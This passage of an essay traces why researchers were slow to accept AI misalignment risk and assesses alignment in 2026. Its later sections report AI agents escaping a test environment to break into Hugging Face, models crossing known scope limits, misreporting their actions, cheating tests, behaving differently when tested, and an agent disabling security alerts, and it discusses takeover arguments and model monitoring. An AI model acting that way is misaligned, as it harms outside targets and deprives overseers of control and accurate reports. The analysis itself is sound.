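Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, pointed out that staying out also has drawbacks. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models better at carrying out tasks, but did not publish the ideas because they would have advanced capabilities. Researchers get no credit for papers they don't write, and the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo has part of his audience because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he admits should make people more sceptical of his advice.

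He recommends that people say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and explain themselves when they change course. If Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic should not advance capabilities, for example, employees and outsiders could have objected when the company began to advance the frontier. Anthropic did put its later promise to pause in writing, so everyone could see when it withdrew the promise in February 2026. But nobody outside the company could enforce it.

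## Why did effective altruists and machine-learning researchers take so long to be persuaded?

Holden Karnofsky, who later directed much of effective altruism's spending on AI safety, first heard the case for worrying about misaligned AI in 2007 but did not accept it until about 2015. He assumed that computer scientists had a good answer to it, because so few of them endorsed it. David Krueger, who was already worried, hoped to hear that answer when he joined a leading machine-learning laboratory as a student in 2013, but he found that most of the researchers there had never thought about the question.

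### A charity evaluator's objections

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with good evidence that they help people at low cost. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) that he began meeting future effective altruists in 2007, including Carl Shulman, and that they told him about the Singularity Institute. So some effective altruists held the concern before their movement had a name. Karnofsky came to the movement through charity evaluation, where people usually ask what a programme has already achieved.

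He never thought the idea was absurd. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He saw no particular reason to assume that a powerful AI would be friendly. But he did not think giving money to the institute would do much good.

Karnofsky (2012) explained his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought the institute's plan was more dangerous than its staff did. He wrote that if the institute designed and switched on an AI it believed to be friendly, the chance of catastrophe would be above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. The theory would be untested, and a small mistake about human values or in the AI's model of the world would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He quoted a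 similar argument by Wei Dai.

His best-known objection was that people could build a "tool" instead of an "agent". An agent works in two steps:

1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data.
2. Carry out that action.

A tool does the same calculation but only shows the user the best action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking that route. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected they could do the same with AGI. A tool AGI might even help people design a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

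He also doubted that AI would jump from narrow programs to AGI. If narrow programs kept improving, they might change the world so much that early theories of friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Programmers already judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so "intelligent" and "friendly" might mean nearly the same thing in practice.

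Some supporters had told him that the institute's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extracts money by promising an enormous but very unlikely reward. The institute's leaders rejected the argument too.

Karnofsky gave great weight to the institute's lack of impressive endorsements. He had seen no public statement in which its best-known backers, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, agreed with its specific views. There was at least one endorsement from industry. In a written exchange with Karnofsky, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right" (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). But Karnofsky was looking for support from a body of experts rather than a single developer.

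### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing. He recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that "just make suggestions" sounded safe only because people had not tried to express it mathematically. The programmers would have to specify what counts as a good suggestion. If the AI were rewarded for accurate predictions, it might make predictions that came true because people heard them, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it. If it were rewarded for good outcomes, it might mislead its users to bring them about. Building a safe tool would therefore require much the same skills as building a safe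 agent.

Explaining a recommendation to the user is also harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible positions. If a more powerful AI recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might be unable to check its reasoning and would have to trust it. I. J. Good described a similar danger in 1970, when he imagined a machine that gained power by giving advice.

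Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, because asking a person would take too long. A systems administrator in the discussion said that at work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

This last point has held up best. Companies first sold language models as chatbots that answered questions, much as Karnofsky had pictured. A safe tool may have been possible, but the companies wanted agents and soon let the models act for themselves. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

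### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had misjudged why experts were silent. In 2012 he believed that every important topic had a community of qualified people, and that the relevant community must have strong arguments against the institute. He guessed that these people were not bothering to engage, and that the distinction between tools and agents might be their reason.

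How much anyone can infer from silence depends on whether the experts have considered the argument. Take some invented numbers. Suppose Karnofsky starts out thinking that the argument has a 50% chance of being sound. Experts who examine a sound argument stay silent 30% of the time, and experts who examine a bad one stay silent 95% of the time. Experts who never examine it always stay silent. If there is a 90% chance that they have examined it, their silence should lower his confidence to 28%:

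0.37 / (0.37 + 0.955) = 28%

If there is only a 10% chance that they have examined it, the same silence is almost no evidence, and his confidence should fall only to 48%.

After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the danger, but were uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

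Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

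In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. The open letter that followed was too broad to count as support for Bostrom, but reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that the experts had no strong hidden counterargument. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

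He had technical reasons too. Researchers were excited about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and about reinforcement learning. Both made it hard to see how a system reached its decisions, and with reinforcement learning an agent might be easier to build than a tool. He had also come to think better of effective altruists, and of long-term projects that cannot be tested along the way.

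Karnofsky asked himself whether he should have changed his mind sooner. He did not think stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people had held him back, although he admitted he had no good way to tell. He remembered changing his mind gradually in response to new observations, not suddenly discovering a logical error. He added that a reader who still held his old views would not necessarily be unreasonable.

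### Did he make the same mistake again?

The field was still tiny when Karnofsky became convinced of its importance. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell.

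In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing AI.

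People objected at the time. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI's real gain was public approval as a safety project. That October, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

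In the first part of his 2026 retrospective, Richard Ngo made the broader charge that Karnofsky had spent eight years undervaluing the argument because the people making it lacked prestige, and had then given most of his money to prestigious institutions instead of to them. Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with a grant of $500,000, and gave Russell's new centre at Berkeley about ten times as much around the same time. In 2017 MIRI got less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety.

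Ngo also thinks the OpenAI grant mattered more than its donors realised. The $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but it was over a fifth of the $133 million they had actually donated, according to the news site TechCrunch.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant denied that OpenAI had depended on it. This person remembered Sam Altman as relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined, and said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's approval may have mattered more than its money, as Hoffman argued. Karnofsky later agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

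Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, explained in 2017 why he did not want to give MIRI more money. He thought its mathematical work on ideal agents had around a 10% chance of being very helpful. One reason was that few AI researchers supported it. Ngo objects that Dewey was deferring to people who did not yet take the danger seriously.

Dewey had considered that objection. He noted that AI researchers were interested in other problems MIRI had raised, such as how to specify values and how to build an AI that accepts correction. He therefore thought their lack of interest in the mathematical work reflected the work itself and not just MIRI's reputation. He also thought highly of MIRI's decision theory even though few philosophers had taken it up, so he did not always defer to professionals. He relied most on Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers,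 who did understand why alignment mattered.

However, those advisers were not independent of the alternatives. They included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI. Dewey's preferred approach drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and Amodei shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In the discussion of Ngo's post, Dai replied that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team to try to build a Friendly AI. Ngo doubted this was still the plan by then, and said MIRI's approach at least failed safely because the theory had to come first. A mathematician who had contributed to that theory wrote that he loved the work but saw little connection to the AI that companies were building.

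In 2012 Karnofsky relied on the silence of people who had not considered the argument, whereas in 2017 Open Philanthropy relied on people who had, so he did not simply repeat his mistake. Seeing a problem early also doesn't prove that someone can solve it. But Ngo's charge applies more strongly to the OpenAI grant, because Karnofsky had just learned how little he could infer about this subject from a famous institution's standing.

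### What Krueger found inside machine learning

*Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger's memoir, describes his years of argument with other researchers. In 2009 a professor told him that neural networks did not work. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just won the leading contest in image recognition. One network in the course wrote text a letter at a time, and its mostly incoherent output included plausible words that it had made up. Krueger had expected human-level AI to take at least a century, but he now thought it might take a couple of decades.

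Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, where Yoshua Bengio became one of his supervisors. He expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry about AI, to be looking forward to humanity's replacement, or not to have thought about the question. A few were looking forward to being replaced, but most had not thought about the question. Over drinks, somebody asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger answered that it would eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

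*Superintelligence* made machine-learning researchers aware of the concern, but they reacted with hostility. Russell had spoken about the danger at an AI conference in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. But Krueger says the researchers around him dismissed Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI and Bostrom's book as philosophy. He thinks they engaged with the subject only because newspapers had covered it and they felt they had to defend their field.

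Bengio thought people were worried about AI because they read too much science fiction. He went on Canadian radio to play down the danger, and sent his laboratory the broadcast and an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger wrote back that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". The email discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

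In 2015, Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, compared worrying about misaligned AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implied that the problem could arise, but that people would have plenty of time to deal with it and could not do much about it yet. Bengio soon moved to a milder version of this view. He thought the concern was valid and a few people should work on it, but that other problems were more pressing.

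*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers, made AI safety easier for other machine-learning researchers to accept. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. Researchers could study such failures with existing methods, and did not need to believe in superintelligence to find them interesting. A leading machine-learning conference also held its first workshop on safety that year.

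Krueger says that other researchers now treated him politely but seldom asked about his work. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared discussing it would hurt their careers.

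Large language models changed this from about 2020. It took skill to get a model like GPT-3 to do things it was capable of, so alignment became commercially useful. Students wanted to work on alignment, while their professors called it a waste of time. From 2021, and especially in 2022, professors began asking Krueger what they should do about the risk of extinction.

In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini, another researcher, describes representing Google at a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, an early language model. He went to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious, but later decided that he had been "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 did no harm because it was not capable enough to do any, and he concluded that the people who worried about its successors had understood the matter better than he had.

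Krueger is not a neutral witness. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Krueger also thinks nearly all the early counterarguments were poor. But the emails he quotes were written at the time, and they support his account of Bengio's first reaction. They also show that he was more hopeful then than his memoir suggests, since he told the laboratory that AI risk was rapidly becoming a reputable scientific field.

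### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away," but that he no longer thought so.

Bengio told the BBC that May that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In July he gave a US Senate committee a similar reason for changing his mind. He and other leading researchers had believed human-level AI to be "decades or even centuries away", and he now thought it might come within years. Both men attributed their change of mind mainly to expecting human-level AI sooner, rather than to a new argument about what goals it would have.

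As late as April 2023, Krueger complained in a *New Scientist* article, *Facing AI extinction*, that many researchers were still playing down the concern. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, initiated by Krueger, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be given the same priority worldwide as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers who raised the subject afterwards could point to the most respected people in the field.

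Researchers still disagreed after the statement. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for deep learning, did not sign it. In 2024 he still argued that language models could not solve problems they had not been trained on.

### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys are a useful check on whether famous people's remarks represent their field. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

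| Survey | Responses | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of such machines by | Wanted society to give safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 | Just under half |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | About 2060 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 | 70% |

The median was already 5% in 2016, a year after Ng's remark about Mars. So the typical respondent did not think the danger was absurd, and the mockery that Krueger met was a poor guide to what researchers would say in private. In 2016 AI Impacts also described Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objectives, and about 70% of those asked thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But more than 60% thought it was less valuable to work on than other problems in the field at the time, which helps to explain the lack of action.

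These figures are rough. About a fifth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2016 replied, and a smaller share replied to the later surveys. Those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In the later surveys, the median estimate was 5% when AI Impacts asked about AI causing extinction or a similar loss of power for any reason, but 10% when it asked other respondents about this happening because people could not control AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Many respondents had probably never estimated such a probability before.

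In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the reasons for their views on AI risk. Most were chosen because they had recent conference papers. About three-quarters said at some point that they expected AGI to arrive eventually. The interviewees were split on whether the main arguments for alignment problems were valid. Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve the problems in the normal course of their work, would test systems before releasing them, or would not give an AI an objective that made it seek power. Some were more worried about people misusing AI. These are real objections, but some interviewees may have thought of them only when Gates presented an argument and asked for a reply.

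For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about basic safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would seek the same means. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of worry, but people who are not worried also have less reason to read about the subject. Some respondents may also have known an idea without knowing its name. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

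### Which causes mattered most?

Before 2014, much of the delay came from people never having heard the argument. Krueger found this in Montreal, and Karnofsky independently heard the same from friends in California. But this can't explain why Bengio and Ng were unpersuaded in 2015, since they had heard enough to reject the concern in public.

People probably took longer to consider the argument seriously because they distrusted its source. Karnofsky says that, for him, the most important fact about MIRI was its lack of standing. When Bostrom, an Oxford professor, made much the same case in *Superintelligence*, it got a very different reception. This suggests that standing mattered, but by Karnofsky's account Bostrom also made the case better, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the distrust was reasonable, since even Ngo, who admires the early writers, concedes that they treated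 informal, abstract arguments as far more decisive than they were.

It is harder to tell how much professional self-interest mattered. Krueger suspects that the pioneers of deep learning did not want to hear that their work might be dangerous just as it was succeeding. He also describes researchers fearing for their careers, which would have kept people quiet. But the field was also slow to accept deep learning itself, which threatened nobody's survival. A former student at MIT recalls that his laboratory dismissed neural networks around 2000, partly because its members could not reproduce LeCun's results. Researchers are often slow to adopt an unfamiliar idea even when they have no reason to fear it. Self-interest also did not stop the heads of three companies with a great deal to lose from signing the 2023 statement.

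For machine-learning researchers, the explanation that best fits the evidence is that they thought AGI was far off. This would explain why many in 2016 considered the problem important but didn't work on it, and Hinton and Bengio said they changed their minds because they came to expect AGI sooner. Yet the 2016 survey respondents gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at everything within 45 years. That is long enough to justify putting off safety research only if the research can be done quickly or can't usefully begin yet. Most researchers seem to have assumed one or the other without looking into it.

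Language models shortened people's timelines and also gave them something to examine, so the two effects are hard to separate. Carlini's story suggests that having a model to examine mattered apart from its effect on timelines. He heard the warnings about future models at the time, but judged those warnings by the model that existed then.

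## Was the delay a mistake?

The delay was a mistake only if misaligned AI is a real danger and worrying about it sooner would have helped. In 2026, researchers who estimated the danger mostly gave figures between about 5% and 50%, high enough to make it worth recognising. It is harder to show that an earlier start would have helped, because much of the early theory was about a kind of machine that nobody has built.

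### How hard does alignment look in late 2026?

Some researchers were hopeful about alignment at the start of 2026. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had just left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment and expected current methods to be enough. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment.

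One reason for optimism is that language models pick up a good understanding of human values from their training text. As recently as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever acquire one, because the dominant method then was trial and error in simulated environments. Companies have also improved their models in small steps, so researchers can learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso doesn't expect any new model to be far enough ahead of the others to take control.

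Evan Hubinger, who looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick what the model Claude 3 Opus would want over what a typical person would want on reflection. But he was still very worried about future models. Researchers have not yet had to supervise a system much smarter than they are. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that they were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

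In March 2026, an alignment researcher argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory) that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 1,000 and does 100,000 tasks a day, so it oversteps 100 times a day. If its successor oversteps at half that rate per task but does a million tasks a day, it oversteps 500 times a day, probably with access to more important systems.

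The same researcher thought that perhaps the best news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, which let companies use some models to monitor others. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and worked together to break into Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI has since disclosed other cases in which its agents entered or probed outside systems, including government systems. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported hacking incidents.

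In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model described its actions less accurately than earlier models did, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

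Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cyberattacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope more often than older OpenAI models did. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

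These events are evidence against the idea that alignment improves steadily as models become more capable, but they don't show that any model wanted to take over. Learning from mistakes worked as it should when OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. It worked less well in July, when the agents broke into a real company. OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

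Christiano (2026) gave a more pessimistic explanation in a series of lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He argued that developers' training methods produce models that want high scores and will cheat or lie to get them. Penalising the cheating that people notice encourages models to stop cheating, but it also encourages them to cheat in ways that people don't notice. He thought that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about even, though he acknowledged that he had no model to calculate this from and no comparable cases. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that no current approach on its own has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

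Researchers also have trouble measuring how aligned a model is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using fixed tests, records of real use, and other AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and might behave better as a result. But OpenAI found that models that think a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

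Some experts still reject the concern. Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover and that centralised control of AI is the greater danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). If he is right, the sceptics weren't late. Most optimists, however, have only lowered their estimates of the risk. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in 2026, told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that technical alignment research was going better than expected, but he still put the chance of disaster at 25%. Even Dalrymple's 5% would justify serious concern about human extinction.

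### Which early predictions fit language models?

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is by a researcher who has followed the field since 2009 and whose estimate of the danger has at least halved. He thinks several early worries don't apply to language models. One was that human values are too complicated to write down. He guesses that a passable description would take about a gigabyte, far too much for programmers to turn into a formula by hand. But language models routinely learn that much about people, and he thinks one small enough to run on a phone could passably describe the values of a single culture.

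Another worry was that a machine might understand the world in concepts so alien that nobody could give it an instruction. People asked, for example, how to tell a machine to fill a box with as much diamond as possible if it might not share our ideas of "diamond" or "box". Language models learn from human writing, so they share these ideas. They also usually work out what a badly worded request means, whereas the machines in many early stories followed the exact words, like a malicious genie.

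They still misread people sometimes. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it assumed that a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered them. The agent applied the instruction too broadly, which is a different mistake from the genie's but had a similar result.

Some defenders of the early arguments say critics have misunderstood them. *Alignment is not that hard* includes the reply that Yudkowsky meant the paperclip story as a warning that an AI trained for one purpose might develop some other, seemingly arbitrary goal. On this account, he never meant it to be about an AI that obeys an instruction to make paperclips. Many people have still read it as a warning about badly chosen instructions, which fits language models less well.

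Bostrom's 1998 objection, that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it, has held up better. Language models make recognising what is good look easy, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised a limit and crossed it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also makes this distinction, and argues that the danger of extinction comes from an AI that doesn't care what people want, since any capable AI will know that people don't want to die.

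Yudkowsky's early worry that an AI might come to value approval for its own sake has held up too. *Alignment is not solved* describes reasoning models that, after developers had trained them heavily by reward, cheated on programming tests or lied. Developers are using this kind of training more, so some old worries that seemed not to apply to language models may become relevant again.

People also expected to get only one chance at alignment. That has been wrong so far, but it could still be true of the first system able to take control. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is very close to one he might have given in 2016. Christiano may have foreseen the problem, or he may be fitting new evidence into an old theory. His claim about cheating is easier to test than his claim about a takeover,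 and has much stronger evidence.

### When should people have started?

Even if the danger is real, starting work on it as early as possible may not have been best. The philosopher Toby Ord considered the question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. His main argument for waiting was that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years on making a certain kind of AI safe may find that developers have built another kind, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary researchers would have done the work anyway.

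Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. A movement that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. People who learn useful skills early have longer to use them. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work, because some recruits go on to recruit others. Ord also thought that research with many steps that each depend on the one before might need an early start, but he was least sure about this.

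He concluded that specific research in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while building the field or improving its direction might be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that helps people decide what to work on, or that makes the subject respectable enough to attract others.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this applies to different starting dates. Suppose somebody has ten years of work to give, counted from the starting date. If they do specific research, it has a 1% chance of suiting the AI of 2025 when started in 1970, 5% in 2000 and 25% in 2015. If they build a field instead, the field doubles every five years until it is 100 times its original size, provided it doesn't die out.

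| Start | Useful years from research | Growth of the field by 2025 | Chance that the field survives | Useful years from building the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.1 | 100 times | 2% | 20 |
| 2000 | 0.5 | 32 times | 30% | 96 |
| 2015 | 2.5 | 4 times | 90% | 36 |

Research is worth more the later it starts. Building a field is worth most if it starts in 2000, when the field would have enough time to grow and a fair chance of surviving. The figure for 1970 depends heavily on the field's chance of surviving, and would rise to 100 if that chance were 10%. A low chance seems reasonable, since funding for AI collapsed a few years later. But in 1970 I. J. Good called for an association to discuss the problem, which is closer to the early work that Ord recommends than to the research he would postpone.

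The table rests on the assumption that every recruit helps. In 2000 the Singularity Institute was trying to hasten superintelligence, and a larger movement would have done so more effectively. The institute had changed course by about 2003, which was fairly easy because so few people were involved. Stephen Casper, who is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, even wants to stop research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he worries less about rogue AI than about a few companies having extremely powerful systems. On his view, an earlier start on alignment could have done harm even if the research had succeeded.

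One argument for starting sooner is that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and work done after that is no use. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should therefore prefer earlier work, other things being equal. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, and suggested concentrating on the field's growth and direction for the next decade. Christiano told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. If it comes that soon, anyone who put off specific research until 2024 will have had about three years to do it.

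### What did the early theory contribute?

Very few people worked on alignment before 2015. If 20 people had worked on it full time from 2001 through 2014, they would have done 280 person-years of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates the total since 2001 at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a central figure of about 10,000. The author got these figures by asking chatbots for rough estimates. If they are roughly right, the early work would be less than 3% of the central figure, so it probably matters mainly for what it led to.

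He also guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the work needed. At the central figure, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. That is more than the 15,000 to 30,000 he estimates for making steam engines safe, but far less than the roughly 3.5 million for the Apollo moon landings and the rocketry behind them.

The early theory has had little obvious influence on today's methods. Developers now train models with human feedback, use one model to grade another's answers against written principles, and use models to monitor other models. They worked out these methods on neural networks, mostly after 2015. The Singularity Institute had hoped to prove that an AI was safe. A participant in the discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) recalls asking Yudkowsky in 2011 whether an AI would rebel against its constraints, as teenagers do.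 Yudkowsky replied that this was why people should invent an entirely different architecture they could prove things about. Companies instead built systems that learn from human writing and whose inner workings are hard to understand.

The same participant criticised the institute's work on what it called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and is designed to build a successor that follows the same rule. It must first prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can't prove this about itself in general. It can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The machine might therefore have to give its successor a weaker proof system, and each successor would have to do the same.

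The participant called this "self-defeating perfectionism", since programmers already prove useful things about complicated software without such a guarantee. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complains more broadly that many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to real machine-learning models. It is about as critical of practical work, arguing that much of it is likely to fail on superhuman systems.

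Defenders can point out that early writers described deception and cheating for reward before any AI could do either. Researchers now deliberately create models with these faults, called "model organisms", to test their remedies. The early writing probably helped them decide what to look for, although anyone who trained models by reward would have come across cheating eventually. Someone else in the 2023 discussion credited twenty years of groundwork with making the danger of extinction a semi-respectable concern. Ord had allowed for this when he made an exception for research that attracts others.

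Theory may also become more useful later. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes the view that alignment resembles P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and needs a new idea that few people are looking for. On that view, a theory can be valuable even if developers don't use it now, because their current methods will fail on a superintelligence. The author doubts that alignment is this kind of problem, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions. Christiano takes the possibility seriously enough to lead the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail.

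### Was it a mistake or a misfortune?

If alignment turns out to be easy, the delay will have done little harm, but it could still have been a mistake. People have to be judged by what they could have known at the time, which is easy to overestimate afterwards. The 2023 discussion began when someone asked why the AI safety community had not spent the previous 10 or 15 years preparing to persuade the public. One reply was that the community could have prepared for many futures that never happened. Another was that the community was tiny and any plan would have been out of date every couple of years. But in 2022, before ChatGPT, one participant had expected a flood of public interest and had switched from technical work to outreach.

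AI researchers in 1970 could not have known that machines would learn from vast amounts of human text, so it was reasonable for them not to start work on specific safety methods. They had less reason to ignore Good's proposal for an association, which would have taken little effort. But the association might not have lasted long enough to help, so ignoring the proposal may have made little difference.

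The founders of the Singularity Institute made a clearer mistake in 2000, because Yudkowsky had already heard Bostrom's objection to the assumption behind their plan. Karnofsky could also have avoided his mistake in 2012 by asking AI researchers whether they had an answer to the institute's arguments, instead of inferring it from their silence.

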